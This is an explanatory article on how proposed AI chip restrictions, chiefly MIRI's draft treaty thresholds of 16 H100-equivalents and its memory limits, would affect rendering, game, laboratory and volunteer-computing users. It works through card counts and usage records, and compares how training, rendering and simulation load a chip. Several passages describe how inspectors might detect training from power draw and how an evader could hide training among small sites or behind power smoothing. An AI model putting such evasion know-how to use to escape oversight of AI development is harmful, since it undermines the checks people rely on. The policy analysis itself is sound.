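# Non-AI work on graphics processors under AI hardware restrictions

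## Graphics processors and the proposals to restrict them

A graphics processor, or GPU, is a computer chip that does many simple calculations at the same time. Engineers built the first ones to draw images for games and design software. Scientists now also use GPUs to run simulations, and AI companies use them to train and run most large neural networks. Several groups that regard advanced AI as dangerous want to limit it by restricting, counting or monitoring these chips. Such rules would also affect people who use GPUs for other work, such as film rendering, game development, molecular dynamics or climate models. How much they would be affected depends on what triggers each rule and whether anyone can distinguish their work from neural network training.

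### What the chip does

A laptop's central processor has a handful of cores, each able to work quickly through a long and varied list of instructions. A GPU has thousands of much simpler arithmetic units, and large groups of them carry out the same instruction together, each on its own piece of data. This suits graphics because the colour of one pixel rarely depends on the colour of the next, so the chip can compute thousands of pixels at once. It also suits physics simulations. A simulation of air flowing over a wing divides space into small cells and applies the same equations to each one, and a molecular simulation applies one force formula to every pair of neighbouring atoms.

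Each artificial neuron in a neural network multiplies its inputs by numbers called weights and adds up the results, so computing a whole layer of neurons means multiplying two matrices. This again consists of many small independent calculations. Chip designers have since added tensor cores, parts of the GPU that only multiply matrices, usually at low numerical precision (with few binary digits per number). The tensor cores in the H100, a common data-centre chip from the American company NVIDIA, perform 989 trillion operations per second at 16-bit precision.

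Training a network means adjusting its weights. The program runs an example through the network (the forward pass) and measures how far the output is from the desired one. It then works back through the layers to find how much each weight contributed to the error (the backward pass), and shifts every weight a little to reduce the error. Large models go through this cycle many thousands of times. Inference is the forward pass alone, with the weights fixed. A chatbot runs inference when it answers a question. Researchers measure the size of a training run in FLOP, the total number of floating-point operations. A common rule of thumb is six operations per weight for each token, or word fragment, of training text, so a model with 8 billion weights that reads 200 billion tokens takes about 10²² FLOP.

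Large models need so much of this arithmetic that GPUs have already become a matter of state policy. The United States now controls their export on national-security grounds. *How Much Progress Has There Been in NVIDIA Datacenter GPUs?* (Del Sozzo et al., 2026) connects these controls to competition between countries over AI. The proposals below go much further.

### Three kinds of restriction

A hardware threshold applies to anyone who holds more than a certain amount of computing capacity, whatever they use it for. It is the easiest kind of restriction to administer, since an inspector only has to count chips. It also covers non-AI work by design, so a rendering studio with enough GPUs is restricted even if nobody there has ever trained a neural network. Accurately classifying the studio's work as non-AI would not exempt it.

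A use-based rule applies to what a chip is doing, so it could in principle allow rendering and simulation. That works only if someone can determine what the chip is running, and the methods for doing so are fallible. The typical error is a false positive, in which inspectors mistake a fluid simulation for AI training and stop it. Even without errors, a rendering studio has to accept being monitored.

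A limit built into a chip makes it run some operations slowly or not at all. For example, a cap on the speed of the links between chips hampers AI training spread over many GPUs. The cap applies whoever owns the chips, so it can also slow a climate model spread over many GPUs, which exchanges data at every time step.

Most serious proposals combine these kinds of restriction. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) compares eight designs for international AI agreements and lists the measures in each. Seven use on-site inspectors, five restrict the bandwidth or latency of connections, and two cap the chips' speed or numerical precision. The most detailed design is the only one that requires owners to gather their chips into monitored facilities, and it uses all three kinds of restriction.

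### The draft agreement and its numbers

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) is a nonprofit whose researchers expect superhuman AI built with current methods to end in catastrophe. In November 2025 it published *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025), a full treaty text with commentary. Under the treaty, a coalition led by the United States and China would halt the development of more capable general AI, possibly for decades. MIRI's *Summary* of May 2026 repeats the main thresholds. No government has taken up the draft, and Scher and colleagues concede that the political will for it does not exist.

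The use-based part restricts training. Anyone may do a training run of up to 10²² FLOP without approval. Between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP, a developer must hand over the training code, give officials access to the data, and get written approval from American and Chinese inspectors. The draft bans training above 10²⁴ FLOP, or above 10²³ FLOP for further training of models that existed before the agreement. These limits are low enough to rule out a training run like that of DeepSeek-V3, which took about 3 × 10²⁴ FLOP and which Scher and colleagues place near the state of the art in August 2025.

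These rules do not apply to ordinary rendering or simulation, because the draft's definition of a training run covers only processes that optimise an AI's parameters. A weather model can perform 10²⁴ operations without adjusting any weights, so it falls outside the definition. A renderer that trains a small network as one of its steps meets the definition, but the draft imposes no requirements on training runs below 10²² FLOP.

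The trouble is that nobody outside a data centre can see a FLOP total. So the draft adds a hardware threshold: states must put every cluster with more than 16 H100-equivalents into a declared and monitored facility. An H100-equivalent is the computing capacity of one H100, and the number 16 comes from asking how far an unmonitored owner could get. An H100 works about twice as fast at 8-bit precision as at 16-bit, so roughly 1,978 trillion operations per second. Real training jobs leave the chip idle part of the time, and Scher and colleagues assume 50 percent utilisation, which they call realistic but optimistic. Sixteen chips then deliver

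16 × 1.978 × 10¹⁵ × 0.5 ≈ 1.58 × 10¹⁶ operations per second.

Dividing each limit by that rate gives the waiting times.

| Amount of training | What the draft does above it | Time on 16 H100s |
|---|---|---|
| 10²² FLOP | requires approval and monitoring | 7.3 days |
| 10²³ FLOP | bans further training of older models | 73 days |
| 10²⁴ FLOP | bans all training | 2.0 years |

At 16-bit precision, every figure in the last column doubles. Under the draft's counting rule, the official total is the 16-bit equivalent or the raw number of operations, whichever is higher, so a developer cannot lower it by switching to 8-bit numbers.

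Scher and colleagues argue that an undeclared cluster just under the line could reach the prohibited scale, but that the two years it would need make this impractical. The 73 days follow from the same arithmetic but support that argument less well, since ten weeks is no great obstacle to someone who wants to retrain an old open model. If that worried the coalition, the natural remedy would be to lower the line, and Scher and colleagues mention 8 H100-equivalents as a possible revision.

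### What counts as a covered cluster

The exact definition of a "covered chip cluster" matters more to non-AI users than any of the FLOP limits. It is any set of AI chips, or any networked cluster, whose total computing capacity or total accelerator memory exceeds that of 16 H100s, which is 15,824 trillion operations per second at 16-bit precision or 1,280 gigabytes of memory on the accelerator chips. An earlier version, *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, on the website of the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, counted only computing capacity. Scher and colleagues added memory to hinder illicit training distributed over many small sites. The addition means the definition covers more owners of cards that have a lot of memory relative to their speed. Forty desktop cards with 32 gigabytes each come exactly to the memory limit, so 41 exceed it.

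Chips form a networked cluster if they share a location, if the links between separate machines add up to more than 25 gigabits per second, or if their owners have networked them to perform workloads together. The threshold is 25 gigabits because home internet connections are slower than that. But the clause about shared workloads sets no minimum speed, so on a literal reading it could cover a volunteer computing project whose participants lend their home GPUs to a common simulation. This is probably unintended, because it is hard to reconcile with a duty to move the cluster into a monitored building.

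The definition doesn't depend on what the chips are used for. "AI chips" include GPUs in general, and also hardware designed for something else that people could effectively repurpose for AI. Scher and colleagues say that no clear line separates AI chips from other advanced chips, and they count capacity to avoid having to draw one. Inspectors must monitor chips that could be configured to train or run AI and that exceed the threshold. Their examples of covered clusters include three eight-GPU H100 servers in one building and "every supercomputer", which includes many that spend much of their time on physics.

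Non-AI work remains legal inside this system at any scale. The commentary describes monitored data centres as doing only non-AI activities or permitted AI activities, such as running old models, but the operator has to prove this. Inspectors may install cameras, measure power draw and network traffic, require the operator to declare its workloads, and rerun some of them to check. If the coalition's technical body decides that the available methods cannot give enough assurance, the operator must switch the hardware off, and the text makes no exception for a machine that only runs simulations. The same article lets the technical body restrict numerical precision to separate AI from non-AI work. That might help some simulators, which often need 64-bit numbers that neural networks do not, but it would not help renderers that need only 16 or 32 bits.

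The technical body would adapt its checking methods to how likely a cluster is to be used for AI and how sensitive the site is. For example, a military or intelligence data centre that exceeds 16 H100-equivalents for purposes unrelated to AI might get lighter or more automated checks, but it would still be checked. The carve-outs for medicine and self-driving cars would not help a film studio, because they permit certain kinds of AI training and leave the cluster rule unchanged.

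### Moving the chips

States would have 120 days to locate, inventory and consolidate their covered clusters. A large data centre could stay where it is, in private hands, with monitoring installed. Under the draft, clusters of less than about 1,000 H100-equivalents would be moved into a smaller number of shared facilities. Their owners may have to give up physical possession of the chips but would still use them remotely. Scher and colleagues do not think this would be too burdensome, since cloud customers already work that way, though the comparison is weaker for people who chose to buy machines instead of renting them. For the United States, they suggest using eminent domain, which requires the government to pay appropriate compensation for property it takes.

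Each state must then update its register of clusters at least every 90 days, with serial numbers where available. It must announce a planned transfer of AI chips 14 days ahead and wait for approval. A broken chip counts as working until the technical body certifies its destruction, and nobody may salvage its parts without permission. These rules would affect a render farm that replaces failed cards every month.

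Koopmanschap and Barten report that satellites reliably detect facilities above 10 megawatts, or about 10,000 H100-equivalents, and may miss smaller ones. States would therefore rely heavily on mandatory declarations, sales records and interviews to find clusters of between 16 and 10,000 H100-equivalents. They could easily find universities and studios that keep proper records this way, but would have more difficulty finding someone hiding a training cluster.

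### Hobbyists and desktop cards

MIRI reassures the public mainly by pointing to price. Sixteen H100s cost around $500,000 in mid-2025, and very few individuals own that much hardware; a few old game consoles would come nowhere near it. A hobbyist would not reach the 10²² limit by accident either, because that takes a week of continuous work on all sixteen chips. MIRI puts one H100 at 3 to 10 times the capacity of most consumer PC hardware, so it would take 48 to 160 such machines to match the threshold. The reassurance seems right for individuals, by a wide margin. It offers little to organisations, and MIRI itself compares 16 H100-equivalents to the cluster of a well-funded university lab.

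The margin also depends on what one measures. In the comments under Rob Bensinger's forum post *A Reply to MacAskill on If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, one reader wrote that an H100 and a gaming card, the RTX 5080, both perform about 50 trillion operations per second, and that the big difference is in memory, 80 gigabytes against 16. According to a follow-up comment, though, the H100 is also much faster at low-precision calculations and faster at moving data to and from memory. The two chips are close in ordinary 32-bit arithmetic, which much rendering uses, but the H100 is much faster at the tensor-core work that the treaty counts.

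Another commenter in that thread, who had helped write the book's online material on chips, went further than the official texts. This commenter expected powerful desktop GPUs that NVIDIA markets for AI to be classified as AI chips, and so controlled, and thought the gap between an H100 and the best consumer cards was probably less than tenfold. They thought banning top consumer GPUs would be "not so bad", but banning laptops would be very costly or impossible. The commenter called these opinions weak and left it to the future technical body to decide what counts as an AI chip.

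That classification would matter even to someone with a single card. The 16-chip threshold determines which clusters must move, but the articles on production and transfer apply to AI chips in general. Read literally, they require officials to track every new AI chip until it is installed in a declared cluster, so none could legally go into a home computer. The commentary describes a looser rule, with only reasonable efforts to monitor sales above one H100-equivalent and no requirement to register every such chip. A final treaty would have to specify which rule applies.

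Other advocates of chip controls would exempt consumer cards. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025), which concerns safeguards built into chips, supports an exemption even though it accepts that leading gaming GPUs are not dramatically weaker for AI than data-centre GPUs and may be better value. It argues that a single buyer hoarding enough gaming GPUs would become conspicuous, and that recalling the cards people already own would be impractical, so restricting new ones would harm trade and access more than it improved safety.

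Such an exemption is safe only while training a dangerous model takes many chips. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that better algorithms cut the computation needed for a given level of AI capability by a factor of three each year. To keep limiting capability to the same level, the cluster threshold would have to fall at the same rate, from 16 H100-equivalents to about 5 after one year, 1.8 after two and 0.6 after three. By then the rule would cover computers in people's homes, which Scher and colleagues consider morally undesirable and perhaps unworkable. Partly for this reason, they also want to restrict research into better training methods. The draft also lets the head of the technical body change the threshold immediately in an emergency, for up to thirty days before the American and Chinese governments have to agree.

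## Usage records: who runs other work on these chips

A hardware threshold affects people according to how much computing capacity they keep in one place. Chip companies publish their sales, a games shop surveys its customers' computers, and supercomputing centres record who uses their machines. These records contain quite a lot of information about who owns GPUs, but much less about what the GPUs are used for.

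### What NVIDIA sells

NVIDIA took in $115.8 billion in the quarter that ended on 25 October 2026, including $107.6 billion from data centres. Blackwood (2026), in *Nvidia third-quarter revenue doubles to $115.8 billion*, puts the data-centre share at about 93 percent and the rest at about $8.2 billion. The rest came from gaming cards, workstation cards for designers and film studios, chips for cars, and various smaller lines.

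Until January 2026 NVIDIA reported those lines separately. It now combines them into a single item called Edge Computing. Our World in Data (2026) compared the eight quarters reported both ways and confirmed that the new item is the sum of the old non-data-centre lines. NVIDIA's finance chief, quoted in PC Gamer's *Another quarter, another quarterly update from Nvidia that doesn't mention gaming*, said it covers PCs, consoles, workstations, mobile-network base stations, robotics and cars. The latest accounts therefore contain no separate figure for gaming or professional graphics.

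NVIDIA's accounts for the same quarter of 2025 listed gaming revenue separately, at about $4.3 billion. They also listed "professional visualization", which covers workstation cards for rendering and design, at about $760 million, or 1.3 percent of the company's revenue. That is probably the closest the accounts come to a figure for film, architecture and product design, but it includes early sales of the DGX Spark, a desktop computer that NVIDIA markets for AI.

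The 93 percent figure can't be read as the share of these chips that do AI, or the other 7 percent as the share that do something else, because data-centre customers include national laboratories that run physics simulations and cloud companies that rent GPUs to animators. Blackwood points out that NVIDIA does not separate training from inference in its revenue, and it does not separate simulation either.

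The other 7 percent also includes AI work. Recent games use DLSS, a set of neural networks that enlarge a small rendered image and generate whole frames between the rendered ones. NVIDIA says in its technical description of the RTX Blackwell gaming chips that DLSS generates the vast majority of pixels. The same chips have a scheduler that lets several AI models run on the GPU at the same time as the graphics. This is inference, not training, so the draft agreement's training limits would not cover it. But it makes it hard to say how much of the work is AI, even for one game on one PC.

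Revenue is also a poor guide to the number of chips. MIRI's price of $500,000 for sixteen H100s comes to about $31,000 each, while PCGamesN's *Nvidia is so dominated by AI* reports that the RTX 5090, NVIDIA's best gaming card, was selling for over $4,000 in 2026. At those prices, one H100 costs as much as nearly eight RTX 5090s, or many more of the cheaper cards. People outside data centres therefore own a much larger share of the chips than their 7 percent share of the revenue.

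### Players

The best record of what players own is the voluntary monthly hardware survey that Valve runs on Steam, its online shop, which sells most PC games. In the November 2026 results, reported in TechPowerUp's *Steam Hardware Survey*, the most common card was the mid-range RTX 5070, in 3.68 percent of surveyed systems. The older RTX 3060 was in 3.57 percent, and the RX 9070 XT, the most common separate graphics card from NVIDIA's rival AMD, was in 1.68 percent.

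Valve publishes only these shares, not the number of systems they are based on. In 2021 it counted 132 million monthly players. If that number is still accurate and the survey is representative, Steam users have about 4.9 million RTX 5070s. Under the draft agreement's measure, those cards would equal roughly 300,000 H100-equivalents, spread over millions of homes with one card in each.

Neither assumption is safe. The survey covers only people who opt in, and its results shift with the mix of countries. The RTX 5070 also came first in February and September, but in both months the number of users with Simplified Chinese settings had jumped. The memory figures look less reliable still. In November the share of systems with 16 gigabytes of graphics memory fell by 9.28 percentage points in one month, with no matching change in the table of card models. TechPowerUp suspects a reporting bug. This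 matters because the draft counts memory as well as speed, and the survey would be an obvious source for how much graphics memory people own.

A survey of this kind also records a machine at one moment, so it doesn't show how the owner uses it over time. A student may play games in the evening, render a portfolio over the weekend and train a small image model in the holidays, but the survey records only one RTX 5070.

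### Studios and offices

Studios are harder to count than players because the chips they buy are not listed separately within the Edge Computing line, and the chips they rent are in a cloud company's data centre. Their working methods are a better guide to how many chips they keep together.

A film renderer can compute frame 1,000 without having computed frame 999. A render farm is therefore a collection of separate machines, with a scheduling program that hands each one a few frames at a time. The machines hardly need to communicate, so the owner can start with a spare PC and add machines as the budget allows. Farms range from a handful of cards to thousands. Architects produce fewer images and often use the same arrangement on a smaller scale, such as by having the office's desktop computers render overnight.

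Video editors usually have one or two cards each. Much of their exporting runs on circuits built only for compressing and decompressing video. The RTX 5090 has three of these encoders and two decoders. Game developers also tend to need a card each, because they have to run the game while they build it. Neither group needs anything like a cluster, although an office full of editors or developers has many cards in total, as calculated below.

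### Laboratories and supercomputers

Molecular dynamics simulates how atoms in a protein or a material move. Most of these jobs are small, and a protein in a box of water usually fits on one GPU. Research groups run many copies from different starting positions because a single run is too short to show everything the molecule does. They can spread those copies over whatever machines they have.

Climate models and large engineering simulations, by contrast, use grids too big for one chip, so they need many closely linked GPUs. In one of the largest jobs, in 2023, Mark Taylor and colleagues ran SCREAM, an American atmosphere model with grid cells about three kilometres wide, on most of Frontier, a supercomputer at Oak Ridge National Laboratory with more than 37,000 GPUs. The model simulated more than a year of weather per day of computing.

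Frontier's use of GPUs is no longer unusual among the fastest supercomputers. Del Sozzo et al. note that the top five machines on the June 2025 TOP500, the standard ranking, all use them. The ranking is based on a test problem in linear algebra, so it doesn't show what work the machines do during the year.

Supercomputing centres award time to projects after scientific review and publish lists of each project's field, leader and hours. The field doesn't show whether a project uses AI, since a biophysics project may simulate proteins, train a network on the simulated proteins, or do both in one job. The centre's scheduler also logs who ran each job, on how many nodes and for how long. Sometimes the program's name identifies the kind of work, as with GROMACS, a widely used molecular dynamics package. But many jobs appear in the log only as Python, which people use for both AI training and a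 good deal of ordinary science. Adding up hours by field therefore gives a reasonable picture of which sciences use the machine, but a bad estimate of how much of its time goes to AI.

The chips these laboratories buy also count heavily under a rule written for AI. Many simulations need 64-bit arithmetic, which gaming cards do very slowly. According to NVIDIA, the RTX 5090's chip runs 64-bit arithmetic at one sixty-fourth of its 32-bit speed. Laboratories that need that precision therefore have to buy data-centre chips. These also have fast tensor cores for low-precision arithmetic, and the draft counts that capacity whether or not anyone uses it.

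The gap between 16-bit and 64-bit speed is growing. Del Sozzo et al. find that the 16-bit speed of NVIDIA's data-centre chips has doubled every 1.43 years, and the 64-bit speed every 2.05 to 3.79 years, depending on the group of chips. If a laboratory replaces its chips with the same number of newer ones that are twice as fast at 64-bit work, its 16-bit speed rises by a factor of 2^(2.05/1.43) ≈ 2.7 on the faster 64-bit trend and 2^(3.79/1.43) ≈ 6.3 on the slower one. A climate group can thus cross a fixed threshold just by replacing old equipment, even though it does no AI and its own work speeds up by less.

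### How many cards make 16 H100s

MIRI estimates that 3 to 10 consumer PCs are equivalent to one H100, so the threshold of 16 H100s corresponds to 48 to 160 PCs. NVIDIA's published specifications allow a more exact calculation.

The draft puts the H100 at 989 trillion operations per second, at 16-bit precision and without the shortcut called sparsity, which skips zeros and doubles the advertised speed. The RTX 5090's figure on the same basis is 209.5 trillion. So one H100 equals 4.7 of these cards, and the limit of 15,824 trillion operations per second allows

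15,824 ÷ 209.5 ≈ 75.5 cards.

The seventy-sixth card crosses the line. This agrees with MIRI's range.

When a tensor core multiplies two matrices, it adds up long lists of products, and the precision of the running total can be either 32 bits or 16. The H100 figure and the RTX 5090's 209.5 trillion operations per second both assume 32-bit totals. With 16-bit totals, the RTX 5090 runs twice as fast, at 419 trillion operations per second, and 38 cards are enough.

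The draft's formula leaves unclear which figure applies. It multiplies a chip's speed by the number of bits in each input, so that a chip doesn't score higher just for working on shorter numbers. The RTX 5090 scores 209.5 × 16 = 3,352 with 16-bit inputs and 32-bit totals, but 838 × 8 = 6,704 in its fastest 8-bit mode. The threshold is 253,184, so a regulator who scored each chip by its best mode would also arrive at 38 cards.

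The result is different again if memory is the measure. The table lists how many cards it would take to exceed each limit, for three current models and for the RTX 3090, a top gaming card from 2020.

| Card | Memory | Cards equal to one H100 in speed | Over the speed limit, 32-bit totals | Over the speed limit, 16-bit totals | Over the memory limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RTX 5090 | 32 GB | 4.7 | 76 | 38 | 41 |
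| RTX 5080 | 16 GB | 8.8 | 141 | 71 | 81 |
| RTX 5070 | 12 GB | 16.0 | 257 | 129 | 107 |
| RTX 3090 | 24 GB | 13.9 | 223 | 112 | 54 |

MIRI's range is too cautious for the most common card on Steam, the RTX 5070, because it takes 16 of them, not 10, to match the speed of an H100. But a cluster of these cards reaches the memory limit first, at 107 cards, which is comfortably inside the range. Fifty-four RTX 3090s would also be a covered cluster, although their combined speed is less than that of four H100s. The memory limit affects workstation cards even more, because studios buy them for their memory, to hold large scenes. The RTX PRO 6000, NVIDIA's current top workstation model, has 96 gigabytes, so 14 of them exceed the limit although each is slower than an H100.

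The memory column depends on the wording of the draft's definition, which refers to "accelerator memory" and so would include any memory on the card. MIRI's *Catching illicit distributed training operations during an AI pause* (2026), which explains the change, describes it as a limit on high-bandwidth memory, a particular technology that stacks memory and gives it a very wide connection to the chip. As Del Sozzo et al. explain, NVIDIA uses it in data-centre chips, while desktop and workstation cards have a cheaper kind called GDDR. If the final text covered only high-bandwidth memory, the last column would not apply to any card in the table, and a studio could own 75 RTX 5090s instead of 40. This may be the most valuable clarification available for film and game studios, and a treaty's drafters could make it in a few words. But it would make enforcement harder, since someone hiding a training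 network could build it from gaming cards.

An individual is unlikely to exceed the limit by accident. Forty-one RTX 5090s would draw about 24 kilowatts at full load, which few homes could supply for long. But the cards would cost at least $164,000, only about a third of the price of sixteen H100s, and a small company could spend that much without thinking of itself as a data centre.

### Real users against the line

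A small animation studio might have 18 cards: one RTX 5090 for each of its ten artists, and four more cards in each of two rendering machines. A modest commercial render farm might have fifteen such four-card machines, or 60 cards. For a university cluster, Scher and colleagues give the example of three eight-GPU H100 servers. Frontier is an example of a national supercomputer. Its original 37,632 GPUs are AMD MI250Xs, each with a 16-bit speed of 383 trillion operations per second and 128 gigabytes of memory.

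| User | Chips | H100-equivalents by speed | H100-equivalents by memory | Covered? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small studio | 18 RTX 5090 | 3.8 | 7.2 | No |
| Render farm | 60 RTX 5090 | 12.7 | 24 | Yes, by memory |
| University cluster | 24 H100 | 24 | 24 | Yes |
| Frontier | 37,632 MI250X | about 14,600 | about 60,200 | Yes |

The small studio is under the limit however a regulator counts its cards. Even at the cards' faster rate, it would have 7.6 H100-equivalents, less than half the limit.

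The render farm's status depends on choices the drafters make. It is under the speed limit at matching precision but over it at the faster rate (25.4). It is also over the memory limit unless the treaty counts only high-bandwidth memory. Its owner could not avoid the limits by putting half the machines in another town, because two halves that render the same film over a network would still be performing a workload together.

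By MIRI's comparison, a well-funded university lab is almost exactly at the limit. A lab could keep two eight-GPU servers, which make 16 H100-equivalents, because the definition covers only clusters greater than 16. Adding a third server would create a covered cluster. Many universities also put the servers of several departments in one machine room to share cooling and staff. Each department might be under the limit while the room as a whole is over it, because the definition counts chips in the same place together and has no exception for separate owners.

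That clause about location would also cover some offices. An RTX 5080 on each of 81 desks exceeds the memory limit, so a game company with 81 developers in one building would have a covered cluster even if it owned no servers. Under the draft, it would presumably have to send the cards to a monitored facility and let its developers work on them remotely. An internet café with 107 RTX 5070s would be covered too, as would a large block of flats with enough gamers in it, if the clause is read literally. Scher and colleagues surely don't intend this, since MIRI, in explaining the memory limit, describes the aim as restrictions that ordinary individuals would never violate by accident. A sensible revision would count only chips that have one owner or that actually work together.

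Frontier's speed is more than 900 times the threshold, and no plausible adjustment of the threshold would exempt it. For the people who run climate models there, continued access depends on whether inspectors can recognise a climate model.

### Volunteer computing

In volunteer computing, members of the public let research projects use their computers' spare processing time. Folding@home, which began at Stanford University in 2000, uses these computers to simulate how proteins move. BOINC, a platform from the University of California, Berkeley, supports many separate volunteer projects, including Einstein@Home, which searches telescope data for signs of spinning neutron stars.

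The volunteer installs a program that downloads a work unit from the project's server. In Folding@home, a work unit is a short stretch of one molecule's motion. The volunteer's GPU computes it over some hours, and the program sends back the atoms' final positions, which the server can pass to another volunteer as the next starting point. The volunteers' machines never contact each other. The researchers combine thousands of these short runs into a statistical picture of the molecule's behaviour.

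One volunteer with an RTX 5070 has about 0.06 H100-equivalents by speed and 0.15 by memory, which would be too little to prompt an inspection of that person's home. Ten thousand such volunteers have 624 by speed and 1,500 by memory. Real projects have been much bigger. In March 2020, after many people joined to help study the coronavirus, Folding@home announced that its combined speed had passed 10¹⁸ operations per second. That is 63 times the draft's limit. The total would be higher by the draft's measure, which would count the cards' 16-bit tensor cores. These are much faster than the 32-bit arithmetic that Folding@home mostly uses.

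Participation has fallen a long way since then, but it takes only 107 volunteers with RTX 5070s to exceed the memory limit.

The projects' own statistics are a poor match for such a rule because they record work that volunteers have returned, while the threshold is based on what the chips could do. Someone who lends a card for an hour each night adds the card's full capacity to the project but very little output. Many volunteers also contribute to several BOINC projects, so one card could belong to several overlapping clusters, and adding up the projects' totals would count it more than once.

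The draft's definition, as worded, probably covers Folding@home because of the clause about shared workloads. MIRI's 2026 explanation confirms that the clause includes any hardware that people connect over a network to compute together, which makes this coverage harder to dismiss as a drafting mistake. The same clause already prohibited training spread over many small sites, before the memory limit made such training easier to detect.

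The 25-gigabit clause may have the same result, because it adds up the bandwidth between all the separate machines in a cluster. If links through the project's server count, 251 volunteers with ordinary 100-megabit-per-second connections would together exceed the limit, even though their traffic is tiny.

A defender of the draft could reply that volunteers do not perform a workload together, because each completes a separate piece and never communicates with the rest. That seems a fair description of Folding@home, but it would be a risky principle to write into a treaty. In the distributed training that worries MIRI, small sites also work on separate portions of the data, then exchange updates to the network's weights. The two cases differ in how often the machines must exchange results and what those results contain, but the definition includes neither criterion.

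MIRI estimates that the memory limit nearly doubles the cost of secretly training a frontier-scale model on unregistered hardware and forces the evader to use five times as many sites, bringing the total to tens of thousands. A blanket exemption for volunteer projects would let the evader claim that every site was doing volunteer work.

Monitoring the volunteers at home is not a realistic alternative. Inspectors could instead check the project's central server, which handles all its work, and the programs it distributes to volunteers. They would have to repeat the check whenever the project released a new version, and compare what the server sends out with what volunteers receive. The draft contains no such arrangement.

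## Analysis of how training, rendering and simulation load a chip

An inspector can measure how busy a job keeps each part of a chip, how much memory it fills, what it sends to other chips, and how much power it draws from moment to moment, all without reading its code. Training produces a fairly distinctive combination of these readings, but each reading alone could also come from some other kind of work.

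### One training step

For example, a developer might train a network with 1 billion weights on many H100s at 16-bit precision. Each chip would hold a full copy of the network and process 16,384 tokens per step. Almost all the arithmetic would be matrix multiplication on the tensor cores.

In the forward pass, each layer multiplies a matrix X, with B rows (one per token) and D columns, by its weight matrix W, with D rows and F columns. This takes BDF multiplications and about as many additions, for a total of about 2BDF FLOP, or two per weight per token. For the whole network, with 10⁹ weights and 16,384 tokens, that comes to 2 × 10⁹ × 16,384 ≈ 3.3 × 10¹³ FLOP, which takes 33 milliseconds at the H100's peak speed. The chip draws close to full power, and its memory fills up during the pass because it has to keep every layer's input for the backward pass.

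The backward pass starts from the error at the network's output. At each layer, it uses an error matrix E, with one row per token and F columns, to compute two products. XᵀE shows how much each weight contributed to the error. EWᵀ gives the error at the layer's input, which is used in the previous layer's calculation. Each product takes as much computation as the one in the forward pass, so the backward pass requires 4BDF FLOP and takes 66 milliseconds.

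Marius Hobbhahn and Jaime Sevilla of the research group Epoch AI calculated the ratio of backward to forward operations for several kinds of network and compared it with counts from an NVIDIA profiler, which miscounts some operations. In the backward pass, the first layer needs only XᵀE because no layer comes before it, so a network with nearly all its weights there has a ratio of 1:1. With very small batches, the weight update becomes significant and the ratio can reach 3:1. Deep networks with large batches, the normal case, have a ratio close to 2:1. The rule of thumb of six operations per weight per token therefore consists of two forward and four backward.

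Each chip has worked on different tokens, so the chips now have to average their corrections to the weights. At 16 bits per weight, the corrections take up 2 gigabytes, and in the usual method each chip sends about twice that amount. Sending 4 gigabytes takes 80 milliseconds over a 400-gigabit link, nearly as long as the arithmetic, and would take 1.3 seconds over a 25-gigabit link. Engineers overlap part of the exchange with the backward pass, but in large runs the tensor cores still spend some time waiting.

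Finally, the chip updates the weights. Adam, a common update method, keeps two running averages for every weight and needs about 18 operations per weight, regardless of batch size. This is very little arithmetic, but the chip must also move about 28 bytes per weight to and from memory, which takes 8 milliseconds at the H100's memory bandwidth of 3.35 terabytes per second. The weights, corrections and averages occupy about 16 gigabytes, in addition to the saved inputs. Inference needs only the weights and some working space, and it has no corrections to exchange.

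The whole step takes about 0.19 seconds at the chips' peak speed, which they rarely reach in practice. All the chips go through it almost in unison, so their total power draw rises and falls. According to *EasyRider* (2026), an H100's power falls by 80 percent within milliseconds when it pauses to communicate, so a job on 50,000 GPUs might swing between 35 and 7 megawatts. *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (2026) models the cycle's length as fixed within a run but different between runs, depending on the size of the model, the batch and the hardware. The cycle's shape also varies, and *Forced Oscillations in Power Systems Induced by Data Centers Hosting AI Workloads* (2026) describes brief dips, alternating bursts and sustained square waves, sometimes with a faster ripple of 5 to 30 cycles per second during the high-power phase.

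These swings can destabilise the electricity grid, so operators have a reason to remove them. *EasyRider* proposes a power supply for each rack that turns a sudden drop into a gradual change over tens of seconds. An operator who installed it would also unintentionally hide much of the rhythm from a meter outside the building. An inspector would then need readings from the chips or from the wiring between the chips and the power supply.

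### Rendering, games and video

A path tracer computes an image by following rays of light backwards from the camera. For each ray, it searches a tree of nested boxes to find the first surface the ray hits. It looks up the surface's colour and material, works out how much light the surface reflects, picks a random new direction and repeats the search. It averages many such paths for each pixel. A 4K frame at 1,000 paths per pixel needs about 8.3 billion paths, each with several searches.

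In ray tracing, neighbouring rays scatter after the first bounce, so each needs data from a different place in memory. *Ray-by-Ray* (2026), which studies the ray-tracing units in the RTX 5090, finds that this access pattern is too irregular for GPUs to combine requests as they normally do, and that the main delay is the wait for each piece of data to arrive. A ray tracer can therefore leave both the arithmetic units and the memory connection partly idle. Del Sozzo et al. note that desktop and workstation GPUs have ray-tracing units, but only some data-centre chips do. Activity in those units is good evidence of rendering, but a renderer on an H100, which lacks them, has to trace rays on the ordinary cores.

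During rendering, the scene stays in memory for the whole frame. Power draw is fairly steady until the frame is finished, then drops while the next scene loads. Some renderers finish by running a neural network that removes noise from the image, which briefly uses the tensor cores.

A game engine usually has to produce each image in less than 17 milliseconds. The main processor updates the positions of characters and objects. The GPU works out which triangles are visible, converts them to pixels, computes shadows and lighting, and applies effects such as blur. Many games then use DLSS on the tensor cores. Each stage loads the chip differently, and the total load depends on what the player is looking at. A limit on the frame rate also leaves the GPU briefly idle until the next frame is due.

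Video encoding uses much less of the chip. The encoder divides each frame into blocks, searches earlier frames for similar blocks, and stores only the differences. It converts these into a form that lets it discard fine detail, then packs the result into fewer bits. On most gaming cards, separate circuits do all this with integer arithmetic while the main cores stay nearly idle. An uncompressed 4K frame takes only about 12 megabytes at ordinary colour depth, so the job needs little memory. An editor who adds effects or corrects colours during export also uses the main cores, which makes the load more like that of a game running without player input.

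### Molecules and grids

A molecular dynamics program simulates the motion of atoms in steps of about 2 femtoseconds (millionths of a billionth of a second). It keeps a list of each atom's neighbors and computes the force between each pair. It handles long-range electrical forces separately, usually by spreading the charges over a grid and applying a Fourier transform. Then it adds the forces from chemical bonds, updates all the velocities and positions, and starts the next step. Simulating a microsecond of motion takes 500 million steps, or about three days at 2,000 steps per second.

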